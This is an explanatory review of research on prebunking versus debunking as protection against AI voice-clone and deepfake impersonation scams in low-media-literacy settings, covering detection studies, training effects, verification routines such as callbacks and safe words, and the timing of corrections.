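# Prebunking versus Debunking Against AI Impersonation Scams Where Media Literacy Is Low

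## What are prebunking, debunking and a synthetic impersonation scam?

A synthetic impersonation scam is a fraud in which criminals use AI-generated voice, images, video or text to pose as a real person or institution. They may phone a mother in her son's cloned voice, or put a politician's face on an offer of aid that does not exist. Prebunking and debunking are two kinds of public education that aim to protect people from such deception. Prebunking prepares people before they meet it, while debunking corrects a specific deception after people have met it or it has begun to circulate. Both terms come from research on misinformation, and it is unclear which approach protects people better against fraud, especially where many have had little schooling or have only recently come online.

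According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), known cases range from executives who authorised transfers of millions to ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as loved ones, but systematic data on how often such crimes happen, or how severe they are, remain limited. Most of what researchers know about protecting people comes from studies of false news, health rumours and ordinary scams. How far those findings apply to cloned voices and faces is a matter of judgement.

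### Inoculation, the main form of prebunking

The idea of inoculating people against persuasion goes back to the psychologist William McGuire. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared people who have never heard one of their beliefs challenged to someone raised in a germ-free environment. They feel sure of the belief but have no practice defending it. A small, safe exposure to the challenge should stimulate their defences, much as a weakened virus does.

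Inoculation follows a fixed order. People first learn that someone may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to pay attention (the forewarning). They then meet a version of the deception too weak to fool them (the weakened dose), followed by an explanation of what is wrong with it (the refutation). When they later encounter the full-strength version, they should recognise it and have an answer ready. For a cloned-voice scam, a radio presenter might warn listeners that criminals can copy a relative's voice, play a short, clumsy example, and point out that the caller demands money at once and forbids the listener to call anyone else. The presenter might add that a real relative will not mind if listeners hang up and ring back on the usual number. Calling back is a verification routine, a fixed habit that works even for someone who cannot hear that the voice is fake.

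McGuire tried the method on 168 students, using four health beliefs that almost nobody doubted, such as the value of a yearly visit to the doctor. When students read no attack on the beliefs, their agreement averaged 12.44 on a 15-point scale. After an essay attacking the beliefs, the average was 9.94. If students had first read a refutation of the same arguments, it was 12.16. The refutation gave almost no protection against arguments they had not met before, and the average was 9.96. McGuire's earlier experiments, which left days between defence and attack, had found protection against new arguments too, and he suspected that people need time to build up reasons of their own. Supplying those reasons along with the refutation also helped, and students who had both averaged 11.25 after reading new arguments.

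The basic inoculation effect has held up, though the protection is partial. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, attacking their beliefs two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students and by 2.22 among untreated students. On antibiotics, one of the two topics, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

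Both experiments measured how firmly students held an opinion, not whether anyone would send money to a stranger. A person on the phone with a supposed relative is not really defending a long-held belief. McGuire thought it risky to extend his results to attacks by friends or by an authority figure in the room, and these are roughly the people impersonators copy.

Inoculation is passive if people read, listen or watch, and active if they practise, often in a game or quiz. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) used a passive form, showing young Instagram users in Britain a 19-second advertisement. It warned them about emotional manipulation and used a fake headline linking yoga to cancer as the weakened dose. The review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of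 Misinformation* gives the game Bad News as an active example. Players take the part of someone who creates misinformation and so learn six of its common strategies.

Designers also have to choose what to inoculate against. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which addresses a particular false claim, from technique-based inoculation, which teaches the methods that many false claims share. For example, warning people to expect a fake video of their chief minister is issue-based, while teaching them that scammers invoke authority and hurry their victims is technique-based.

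Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, built their Indian training game around techniques because these outlast any one story. Fransen and colleagues are more doubtful. McGuire's treatment strengthened a particular belief, whereas a lesson on techniques leaves people to spot the trick each time, and they may still feel a message's pull even when they know it is manipulative. McGuire's result with new arguments gives some support to that doubt, at least when the lesson and the attack come close together.

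*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* uses "prebunking" as a colloquial name for neutralising a falsehood before people take it in. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) observe in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* that researchers now also apply the term to warnings and labels that contain no weakened example and no refutation. Under this wider usage, a text message that says only "beware of fake calls" counts as prebunking but not as inoculation, so disappointing results from a trial of such messages would be weak evidence about inoculation.

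### Debunking and how a correction works

In *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) call a correction a retraction if it only denies a claim and a refutation if it explains why the claim is false. The difference matters because people often keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, participants read that arson probably caused a fire and later learn that it did not. When asked what the authorities should do, they often still reason as if someone had set the fire, even though they can recall the correction.

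The two main explanations both start from the observation that a correction does not erase the original claim from memory. In the first, people never properly connect the correction to the claim, so they remember the two separately. In the second, they store the correction well enough, but the claim comes to mind more easily because it feels familiar, and they recall it without recalling that it is false.

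*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) recommends opening with the truth, then mentioning the falsehood, explaining why it is wrong, and closing with the truth again. The falsehood should appear only once, directly before the correction, because repetition makes claims feel true. Suppose criminals circulate a video of a bank's director promising to double deposits. A correction in this format would say that the bank has no such scheme; that a video claims otherwise; that criminals made the video with AI and are collecting the deposits themselves; and that the bank accepts deposits only at its branches and registered agents. The last part gives people something to do instead, which "this video is fake" would not.

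### How an impersonation scam unfolds

Most scams pass through three phases. Roy and colleagues, who collected 31 victims' stories from India, call them hook, interaction and closure. The hook catches the target's attention. During the interaction, the scammer builds trust and exploits fear, hope or a sense of duty. At closure, the target hands over money or information. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how scam conversations develop, similarly divides them into initial contact, engagement and termination. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) described a hook, a line and a sinker in romance-based investment scams. In their compounds, low-level workers, who made up 87% of the workforce, handled the hook and the line, then passed the victim to managers to take the money.

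The middle phase varies most in length. Romance scammers put much time and labour into it, whereas a caller who claims to be a relative in trouble can go through all three phases in one conversation. A shorter interaction leaves less chance for a bank or neighbour to intervene, or for the target to reconsider.

AI fakes enter this sequence in two ways. In broadcast impersonation, criminals show one fake to many people. In September 2026, for example, deepfake videos of the chief minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu offered financial aid on Facebook and other platforms and directed viewers to a WhatsApp number (OECD, *AI Deepfake Video Impersonates Tamil Nadu Chief Minister in Financial Scam*, 2026). In one-to-one impersonation, criminals prepare a fake for a single target. Foran's *It sounded like my brother* (2026) describes an Ontario woman who lost more than $12,000 after a phone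 call from someone she took for her brother. This kind of scam, which researchers call the "grandparent scam", predates AI, but attackers now sometimes add AI-generated audio or video (*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, 2025).

Police and journalists can find a broadcast fake video, show it and explain it. Nobody outside the family hears the brother's call until the victim tells someone, so nobody can correct it publicly in time to help. The Tamil Nadu case shows that scammers can combine the two forms, since the video was meant to draw people into a private chat, where the rest of the scam was to happen. A public correction could reach people who had seen the video, but it could not directly reach the chat.

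Lewandowsky and colleagues offer the standard advice that a myth may not be worth debunking if it is not spreading widely or has little potential for harm. For scams, limited spread is a poor reason not to debunk, because a fake that only one household hears can still take all of that household's savings.

### What "after the fact" means for a rumour and for a payment

McGuire also tested the reverse order, with the attack before the refutation. Beliefs recovered to 12.31, compared with 12.16 when the refutation came first, and across all his comparisons the order made no reliable difference. He cautioned that everything had happened in a single two-hour session, but the result still shows that a damaged belief can be repaired. For example, a parent who hears a vaccine rumour can still take the child to the clinic after hearing a good correction.

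Des Healey, a kitchen fitter from Brighton, put £76,000 into a fake bitcoin scheme after he saw a deepfake of the British consumer-finance broadcaster Martin Lewis on Facebook, according to the OECD's *Deepfake Scam Uses AI to Defraud Man of £76,000* (2024). Exposing the video could protect later viewers but could not, on its own, return Healey's savings. For scams, it is therefore better to distinguish four moments than just "before" and "after".

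Any protection given before a scammer makes contact is prebunking. It may be a lesson about scammers' tactics or a routine such as a family safe word, which a voice expert recommends in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026).

Debunking can still prevent a loss if it reaches the target after the scammer makes contact but before the target sends money, as when a sister says "that wasn't him, I've just spoken to him". A payment-time warning, meaning an alert, check or delay while the target is about to send money, can work in the same interval. Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga (2026), in *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*, list such deliberate pauses among the measures with some evidence of success, reasoning that people need time to reconsider a risky transfer.

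Debunking soon after a payment helps only if someone then stops the money. In 2023 a retired man in Kozhikode, in the Indian state of Kerala, sent 40,000 rupees to a caller who used an AI-generated face to pose as a former colleague on a WhatsApp video call. Onmanorama (2023) reported that the money had already moved from one bank to another when police asked for a block. The second bank froze the account, and police traced the full amount, according to Kerala Kaumudi (2023). Debunking helped in this case because it led to a report, which led to the freeze.

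When a correction comes long after payment, the criminals have had time to spend the money or move it out of reach. The correction may still keep the victim from paying again, and the victim's story can warn others.

The same message can also be both prebunking and debunking, depending on who sees it. A police notice about a fake video debunks it for people who have watched it and prebunks it for people who have not. Studies that compare the two approaches on belief alone do not measure payment, the point at which a scam's harm becomes hard to reverse.

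### Low media literacy and how studies measure it

In a 2025 statement, van der Linden and colleagues define media literacy as the ability to evaluate print and online messages, and digital literacy as the skill to carry out tasks online. They add that the boundary between the two is increasingly blurred. A low-media-literacy setting is a population in which many people have little practice in judging where messages come from, often because they had limited schooling or came online recently.

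Researchers in such places seldom have a direct test of that ability, so they tend to ask easier questions: how many years of schooling someone has had, how long and how often they have used the internet, whether they can read a short text, and whether they have sent or received money by phone. These are stand-ins, and they do not always agree. Van der Linden and colleagues report that people with more education endorse misinformation less. But adults over 65 share more false news than younger people, even though they are better at telling true headlines from false ones, and nobody has fully explained why.

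Experience with digital payments is an especially awkward measure because someone who has never used mobile money has had no practice with fake payment requests, but also has no mobile account for a scammer to empty. Reading ability is more basic because it limits which lessons can reach a person. McGuire's defences were essays of about 600 words, so someone who cannot read them would need the same content by radio, in person or through interactive voice response (IVR), an automated phone service that plays audio and takes answers by keypad.

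The original experiments tested university students, and van der Linden and colleagues note that tests of prebunking outside North America and Western Europe are still scarce. Applying the theory to a village of first-time phone users is therefore an extrapolation, even for scams that don't use cloned voices.

### Discernment and overcaution

Discernment is the ability to tell deceptive messages from genuine ones. Training can make people overcautious, meaning that they reject more genuine messages as well as more scams, with no gain in discernment.

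In an invented example, a market trader named Grace receives five scam messages and five genuine ones from her bank, her clinic and her family. One simple score for discernment is the share of scams she rejects minus the share of genuine messages she rejects.

| | Scams rejected (of 5) | Genuine messages rejected (of 5) | Correct answers (of 10) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 2 | 1 | 6 | 40% − 20% = 20 points |
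| After lesson A | 4 | 1 | 8 | 80% − 20% = 60 points |
| After lesson B | 4 | 3 | 6 | 80% − 60% = 20 points |

Both lessons double the number of scams she catches. Lesson A improves her judgement, while lesson B only makes her overcautious. The two lessons would score equally well on a test made up of only the five scams.

Overcaution is sometimes worthwhile, since one scam can do far more harm than one ignored message. But genuine messages usually far outnumber scams. If ten messages in every thousand are scams, lesson B leads Grace to reject four more scams and 396 more genuine messages. That is worthwhile only if falling for a scam harms her more than 99 times as much as ignoring a genuine message, which may well be true of a scam that takes her life savings but probably isn't true of small thefts.

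It therefore matters what a study asked people to judge. In the Instagram trial, van der Linden and colleagues found that 60% of those who had seen the video identified the manipulation in a test headline, against 38% of the comparison group. The gap is large, but the poll showed only one headline, which was manipulative, so it did not test how viewers would treat an honest one. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing scams and genuine messages in their ten-item test. According to the 2025 statement, a study can also make participants more sceptical simply by showing them more false items than true ones.

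Lessons about persuasion techniques carry a particular risk of making people too cautious, because honest communicators use the same techniques. Bruns and colleagues found appeals to authority, loaded language and five other persuasion techniques in both mainstream and misleading coverage of climate change. When they added these techniques to true and false statements and showed them to 5,121 Europeans, agreement fell mainly for the true ones. The experiment didn't test scams, but a genuine fraud alert from a bank also invokes authority and asks for a quick reply, and a customer who has learnt only to distrust those signs may ignore it.

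## Can people recognise a cloned voice or face, and can they be taught to?

The obvious thing to teach people is the signs of a fake, such as a flat tone, an odd pause or a hand with merged fingers. This helps only if ordinary people can notice these signs once they know what to look for, and if the signs are still there when a criminal rings.

### How well people judge voices and faces

The largest listening study so far, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used a public online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. Each round played one English clip, equally likely to be real or fake. Players could replay it before answering, and the game then told them whether they were right. They caught 71.2% of the fakes and accepted 64.1% of the real recordings. In a 2021 version, with 472 players and 13 voice generators instead of 138, both figures were just under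 73%. The discernment score used earlier for the trader Grace (fakes rejected minus genuine items rejected) therefore fell from about 46 points to 35, nearly all of it because people rejected more genuine speech.

Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of real recordings. That may be right, but two of the three collections of real speech they used appeared after 2021, so players may just have heard harder clips. The players were also volunteers, mostly young, who had come to a website to look for fakes.

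*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an actual scam. The researchers wrote the openings of four fraudulent calls (a bank alert, a tax demand, a lottery win and a game-show prize) and produced human and AI versions of each, some calm and some urgent. Twenty-two American listeners heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, labelled each one human, AI or unsure, and got 37.5% right. The researchers describe this as worse than chance, which they put at 50%. But they counted "unsure" as wrong, and guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, so it is safer to say that the listeners could not tell human voices from AI ones.

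Listeners' most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones. Many took an "um", a pause or an audible breath as proof that the speaker was human, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into both the AI and the human versions. About 41% had taken some cybersecurity training, and they got 9.6 clips wrong on average, against 10 for the whole group. The sample was tiny. The clips also used generic AI voices, so the study did not test whether people can recognise a clone of a particular person's voice.

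Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial service, using two short recordings of each. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without any hint that some voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same person" for 83% of the pairs containing a real voice and its clone, and for 11% of the pairs containing two different but similar-sounding people. A second group of 300 judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices.

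These listeners were judging strangers' voices. A mother knows her son's voice far better, which might help her, but she would hear it in distress and over a phone line. The study *It Really Worked!* simulated such scam calls with 14 participants in seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a trusted caller ID. It aimed to record how people experienced the call, and its sample is too small to estimate how often the scam would succeed.

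Cloned faces are no easier to recognise than cloned voices. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports the finding in its title, even though the researchers barred mobile phones so that viewers saw the pictures at a reasonable size. Someone who sees a fake celebrity advertisement on a small, cheap phone has less detail to judge by.

Whether people tend to accept fakes or doubt real speech seems to depend on what they expect. The players in Müller and Choong's game, who were looking for fakes, leaned towards doubt. Barrington and colleagues' second group leaned slightly towards acceptance, and their first group, who had no reason to think about AI, mostly accepted the clones. Someone who gets an unexpected call from a relative is more like that first group, though after a frightening public campaign they might behave more like the game's players.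 Someone as accurate as the second group who received 999 genuine calls and one cloned call would wrongly suspect about 326 of the genuine calls and still have a 39% chance of missing the clone.

### What training adds, and for how long

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI-generated images with no lesson, using 1,200 American participants. The first lesson was a set of written hints about common errors, such as missing fingers, impossible shadows and garbled lettering. The second added an example picture to each hint. The third turned the same material into a timed game in which people clicked on the error. The fourth gave practice on ten images with right-or-wrong feedback but no hints, and the fifth explained in a paragraph how image generators work. Everyone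 then judged ten fake and five real images, and did the same with a new set two weeks later. The last two columns below show the results using the same discernment score.

| Lesson | Fakes spotted | Real images accepted | Discernment at once | Discernment after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 45 points | 45 points |
| Written hints | 68.8% | 83.0% | 52 points | 49 points |
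| Hints with pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 54 points | 49 points |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 47 points | 44 points |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 44 points | 49 points |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 48 points | 45 points |

Only the first two lessons, written hints and hints with pictures, raised the share of fakes people spotted by more than chance could explain. The gains were 7.5 points and 13 points. After two weeks, neither group did reliably better than people who had no lesson. By then the feedback group, which had shown no measurable gain at first, scored as well as the two hint groups, which shows how much these scores vary by chance.

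The researchers conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive. The picture group accepted real images four points less often than the group with no lesson, and the data are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about nine points. Some of the 13-point gain may therefore be due to overcaution.

The participants were also well educated. About 86% had more than 12 years of education, and one of the 1,112 had six years or fewer. Both lessons that worked relied on written English.

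Inoculation has a similar record on video, with the same gaps. Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, gave some people a written warning about political deepfakes (passive inoculation), others a game in which they had to identify deepfakes (active inoculation), and the rest nothing. Participants then watched a fake video of Joe Biden or Donald Trump talking about abortion. Both kinds of inoculation made the fake less credible and made people more inclined to look for more information, although the researchers had expected the game to work better than the warning. Yet people who saw a fake that contradicted their views came to agree more with its message, so doubting a video may not stop people from being persuaded by it.

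According to Zhang in *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, participants saw only fake videos. Like the Instagram trial, the experiment therefore cannot show whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious, and Zhang adds that nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts. *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* is a better test of discernment because its 297 participants classified ten videos as real or fake. Those who had first watched an inoculation video were more accurate by about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate gain. They also felt more able to spot fakes, which could do harm as well as good, since Bhatti and colleagues' listeners were confident in their wrong answers.

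Voices seem harder to teach than pictures. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), short training on what to listen for brings modest gains at best. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues played about 12 minutes of labelled human and AI voices to 30 Mandarin speakers aged 20 to 32. Their sensitivity to the difference between human voices and the best clones rose from 0.27 to 0.34, on a scale where zero means guessing. For a listener with no leaning either way, that is roughly a move from 55% to 57% correct, a gain too small to distinguish from chance variation. Brain recordings did show a new response to the difference between human and AI speech, so listeners' brains may register a difference that they cannot yet use to tell the voices apart. Training also changed how listeners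 answered. One explanation the researchers offer is that people noticed that two-thirds of the training voices were AI and started giving that answer more often.

Practice with feedback did slightly better in Müller and Choong's game. Players got 67% right in their first five rounds, and those who went past 15 rounds got 71%. Accuracy soon levelled off after that. Some of the gain may come from weaker players giving up.

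### What is known outside Western samples

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which 529 English and Mandarin speakers classified 73% of clips correctly, about the same as in the 2021 game. It also cites experiments in which differences in accent swayed people's judgement of whether two recordings came from the same person. That could matter in families that speak several languages, but these studies did not test people with little schooling or use African or South Asian languages.

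The African evidence comes from *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026), a survey of 31 professionals, 97% of them Nigerian and most living in Britain or the United States. Nearly a quarter said that an AI-enabled scam had targeted them in the past year. Oluwasanya reports that people who put more effort into checking messages, and who felt surer of recognising AI content, were less vulnerable. But the "vulnerability index" was calculated from those two answers, along with worry about scams and having been a target, so the way it was built largely explains the link. A survey like this also cannot show cause, and every respondent had a university degree.

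Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how Sudanese users of X reacted to two recordings during the civil war. The first was an AI-generated conversation in which the army's commander appeared to order attacks on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82% rejected the post and 9% accepted it. The reasons were mostly political, so the high rejection rate is weak evidence that people could detect the fake. Distrust of the person who posted it made up 37% of the reasons Mohamed coded, and only about 10% mentioned AI. The second recording was genuine, but the politician caught on it claimed that AI had made it. Of 105 comments, 91% rejected his claim, many because the commenters thought AI in 2023 could not produce overlapping voices and private jokes.

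Comments that other users liked are not a sample of the public, and they cannot show why people believed what they did. Still, the pattern is worrying for scams, because judging a recording by who sent it is a sensible rule that fails when an impersonator appears to be someone the recipient trusts.

People in Sudan have also doubted real material. After rumours that the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti had died, the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of him. Mohamed reports that only 52.6% believed it was real. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an American study in which 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats recognised that a clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19 was authentic. Neither result concerns scams, but both suggest that people use the possibility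 of a deepfake to dismiss things they would rather not believe.

### Do lessons about flaws go out of date?

The argument against teaching people to look for flaws in cloned voices and faces is that developers keep removing those flaws. For example, the claim in the comments on the Sudanese politician that "AI can't do overlapping voices" was reasonable to believe in 2023 but would be dangerous to teach now.

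In listening tests, Müller and Choong's players caught 75.4% of the fakes from one older family of generators but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are also the easiest for a criminal to use. For faces, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) catalogued the visible flaws that different generators leave and built lessons from them. Lessons matched to a particular generator worked better than general ones. But a village teacher cannot know which generator the next scammer will use, so general lessons are the realistic choice.

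However, the share of fakes that people caught fell only from 72.9% to 71.2% across the two rounds of the game, in about five years, despite great progress in speech generation. It should have fallen further if flaws were vanishing as fast as assumed. Müller and Choong respond that the average mixes old and new systems. Players caught about 75% of the fakes from older kinds of generator and 65% from commercial services and the newer language-model systems. That comparison doesn't test whether lessons expire, because nobody taught those players what to listen for. A proper test would involve teaching people one set of flaws and then checking how well they catch each new generation of fakes.

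Even if training permanently improved people's ability to tell cloned voices from human ones, it would not teach them whether a call is a scam. Every clip that Bhatti and colleagues played was a scam, including those recorded by people, so a listener could correctly identify a voice as human and still be listening to a scammer.

### Verification routines and how they fail

A verification routine, such as calling a son back on his usual number, avoids both problems because it works equally well against a perfect clone, a poor one and a human mimic. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues more generally that organisations should stop accepting a familiar voice or face as proof of identity and check in some other way. The routine is also kinder to honest callers, since calling a real relative back only makes him wait, while a listener who judges by ear will sometimes reject him.

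But routines fail too. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* reports on focus groups with 37 Americans aged 70 to 94. Many already rang relatives to check suspicious messages, but some pointed out that this doesn't help if the relative doesn't answer. Others had agreed code words with their families, or would ask a question that only a relative could answer. One woman told a caller who claimed to be her grandson that she had three grandsons, and asked which one he was. He hung up, but a caller who had looked up the family on social media might have given a name.

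Some participants followed their families' advice to ignore all unknown callers, and this overcaution made them miss important messages such as urgent medical notices.

The more basic problem is that people use a code word or call back only if something seems wrong, and a good clone is meant to prevent that suspicion. They could instead call back after any unexpected request for money or a PIN, however familiar the voice. This is more demanding because it means checking on relatives who are telling the truth, and families would need to agree beforehand that nobody will take offence.

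Scammers can also try to stop the target from calling back on a saved number. A caller may insist that the target stay on the line, or say that their usual phone has been stolen, which explains the strange number and makes calling back seem pointless. Preparing people for these excuses is a form of inoculation, and a warning shown during the call might help someone who has forgotten the lesson. A familiar number on the screen proves little because scammers can fake caller ID, so the check depends on the target dialling the saved number afresh.

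A household that shares one phone, has no airtime left or lives far from the relative may have no second channel to check a call. A safe word works better here because the target can ask for it during the call, but people must agree on it in advance and remember it while frightened. It makes sense to teach both methods, with asking a neighbour or waiting until the next day as a fallback. Neither method helps much against broadcast impersonation, such as a fake aid offer from a chief minister. Viewers have no safe word with the minister, so they would have to ask at a government office or bank branch they already know.

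There is little evidence that any of this reduces losses to cloned voices. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends code words, and the campaign site Stay Safe Online lets visitors talk to an AI voice that may cry or shout before explaining how to use a code word. Neither reports results. The focus groups recorded what people do and what they think would work, but did not test it. In the closest thing to a trial, researchers tested the stop-check-act routine in Uganda, but on ordinary scams rather than cloned voices.

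## Does it work better to warn people before a falsehood or to correct it afterwards?

Public education doesn't necessarily work best before people meet a falsehood, even though a family has to agree on a safe word before a scam call comes. A correction also teaches people something for next time, and they may remember it better because they have just seen the falsehood. Psychologists have compared the two approaches directly by giving some people a message before a falsehood and others a message after it. These experiments used misinformation such as false headlines and misleading articles. None involved a scam or a cloned voice, so applying any of their results to impersonation fraud is an extrapolation.

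### Experiments that tried both timings

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, found the clearest advantage for correcting afterwards. In two experiments, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 36 social media headlines, half true and half false. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside, some saw it straight after giving their rating, and a control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again, without tags. Compared with the control group, people who had seen the tags after rating misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines, and those who had seen them alongside misjudged 8.6% fewer. People who had seen the tags first misjudged 6.6% more headlines in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other.

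These are relative changes, and the absolute ones were small. Belief in the false headlines fell by 0.12 points on a four-point scale when the tag came last. The tag also increased belief in the true headlines, again most when it came afterwards, which suggests that confirming genuine messages can be as useful as exposing false ones.

Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of prebunking and debunking interventions for implied versus explicit misinformation*, tested a full rebuttal, which gives reasons that a one-word tag does not. They showed the same text to some people before a misleading article and to others after it. The article suggested that middlemen pocket the money from fair-trade products, and the rebuttal cited a researcher, gave evidence and explained the article's tricks (fake experts and anecdotes). The 735 American participants answered questions within minutes.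 Reliance on the false claim was 0.73 standard deviations lower than with no rebuttal when the rebuttal came first, and 0.89 lower when it came last. Both effects are large, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

In a larger experiment in October 2022, 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland each read one misleading article about climate change or Covid-19 vaccines. The prebunk explained common misleading strategies, while the debunk did this and also refuted the article's claim. Both roughly halved the odds that someone strongly agreed with the claim. With the debunk, about 3 percentage points fewer people agreed with the claim than with the prebunk, and about 3 points fewer would have shared the article approvingly. The two were equally effective at making the article seem less credible.

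Everyone in that experiment answered immediately. *Timing Matters* (2026), by Lorko, Čavojová and colleagues, examines what happens after a delay, using one laboratory and three online experiments with 3,066 people. Most of the claims concerned the Russo-Ukrainian war, and the last experiment added politics, climate and health. *Nie sme kukurica* (2026), a Slovak commentary by Priesol, Jalakšová and colleagues from the same team, describes two of the four experiments in detail.

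The first of these two studies divided 655 Slovaks into four groups. The first group rated the false claims and then read a factual correction. The second read the correction and rated the claims immediately afterwards. The third read the correction but did not rate the claims until two weeks later, and a control group read no correction. After two weeks, trust in the claims was 6.1 percentage points lower in the first group than in the control group, and 4.5 points lower in the second. The correction had no effect in the third group.

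The second experiment, with 1,266 people, gave less clear results. Once the researchers controlled for people's other characteristics, only the health claims showed a reliable effect, which was 8.3 points for correcting afterwards and 5.9 points for prebunking with an immediate rating. Without the immediate rating, prebunking again had almost no effect.

The third group's experience most resembles that of someone who attends a scam lesson and gets a fraudulent call weeks later, so its result is discouraging. But the participants had read facts about particular claims, which are easy to forget, and hadn't practised a routine such as calling back.

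By contrast, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) found some advantage for prebunking in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*. They surveyed 3,772 Americans just before the 2022 midterm elections and 2,949 Brazilians about four months after Brazil's presidential election. The corrections quoted allies of the losing candidate who accepted the result, while the prebunk warned that some groups were spreading false claims and explained how officials keep the vote secure. In the United States, 71.8% of the control group said Joe Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 76.1% of those who read the corrections and 75.4% of those who read the prebunk. Only the prebunk had detectable effects on beliefs about fraud one to three months later, although neither message's later effects differed reliably from its initial ones. In Brazil, the prebunk did better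 than the corrections on four of six measures of confidence and suspected fraud, and on all three measures of factual knowledge.

This is a weak test of timing, because the two messages had different content and nobody saw a new falsehood during the experiment. Most participants had probably been hearing claims of fraud for months or years, so by the definitions used here, the "prebunk" was partly a debunk.

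### Why a correction can last longer than a warning

Brashier and colleagues attribute their result to feedback. Readers who have just judged a headline learn from the tag whether they were right. People learn more from such feedback when it surprises them, for example when they were confident but wrong, or unsure but right. When the tag comes first, readers don't need to judge the headline, so they may skim it and never store it in memory as false.

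People may still be influenced by a corrected claim because they forget the correction, rather than because they refuse to give up the belief. If refusal were the cause, prebunking should have worked better than correcting afterwards, since a reader who knows from the start that a headline is false has no belief to give up, but it worked less well. Brashier and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people store both the claim and its correction, and that the correction fades first. If so, corrections need to be memorable, and feedback seems to help.

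The Slovak experiments partly fit this account, since the effect of prebunking lasted only when people immediately used it to rate the claims. But people may simply have remembered their first ratings and repeated them two weeks later.

If feedback is what matters, it doesn't have to follow a real deception. A trainer can play a sample call, ask listeners whether they would send the money, and then tell them it was a scam. The feedback is a correction within the exercise and a prebunk against later scams. So Brashier's experiment, which people usually cite in favour of fact-checking, also supports active inoculation in which people commit to an answer. The evidence that this works for AI fakes is thin. Geissler and colleagues gave people practice with feedback on AI-generated images and found no measurable gain at first.

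Inoculation theory gives the forewarning a larger role. Carey and colleagues tested this in a later wave of their American survey, which 2,030 people completed. They gave some people the prebunk with its warning and others the same facts without it. The facts alone reliably improved five of six measures of confidence and suspected fraud. With the warning, none of the six improved reliably, although the two versions differed clearly from each other on only one. Both versions reduced belief in false statements, which was 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% with the warning and 10.6% without it.

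Carey and colleagues conclude that the new information produced the effect. They also found that the warning weakened the effect on Republicans' factual beliefs, perhaps because it sounded partisan. Similarly, in the European experiment, 31.6% of people who read a prebunk thought it was trying to manipulate them, compared with 25.9% of those who read a debunk.

Fraud is less divisive than elections, so a warning about criminals may not cause the same resentment. Still, a scam lesson should probably spend more time on usable facts, such as that the bank never asks for a PIN over the phone, than on telling people to be careful.

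### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What the prebunk contained | When people answered | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brashier and colleagues | A "true" or "false" tag for the exact headline | After a week | Correction, clearly |
| Tay and colleagues | A rebuttal of the exact claim and its tricks | At once | About equal |
| Four European countries | General misleading strategies only | At once | Correction, slightly |
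| Priesol and colleagues, war claims | Facts against the exact claims | After two weeks | Correction, unless people rated the claims right after the prebunk |
| Carey and colleagues | A warning and facts about election security | At once, and in the US also after one to three months | About equal at first in the US; prebunk in Brazil |

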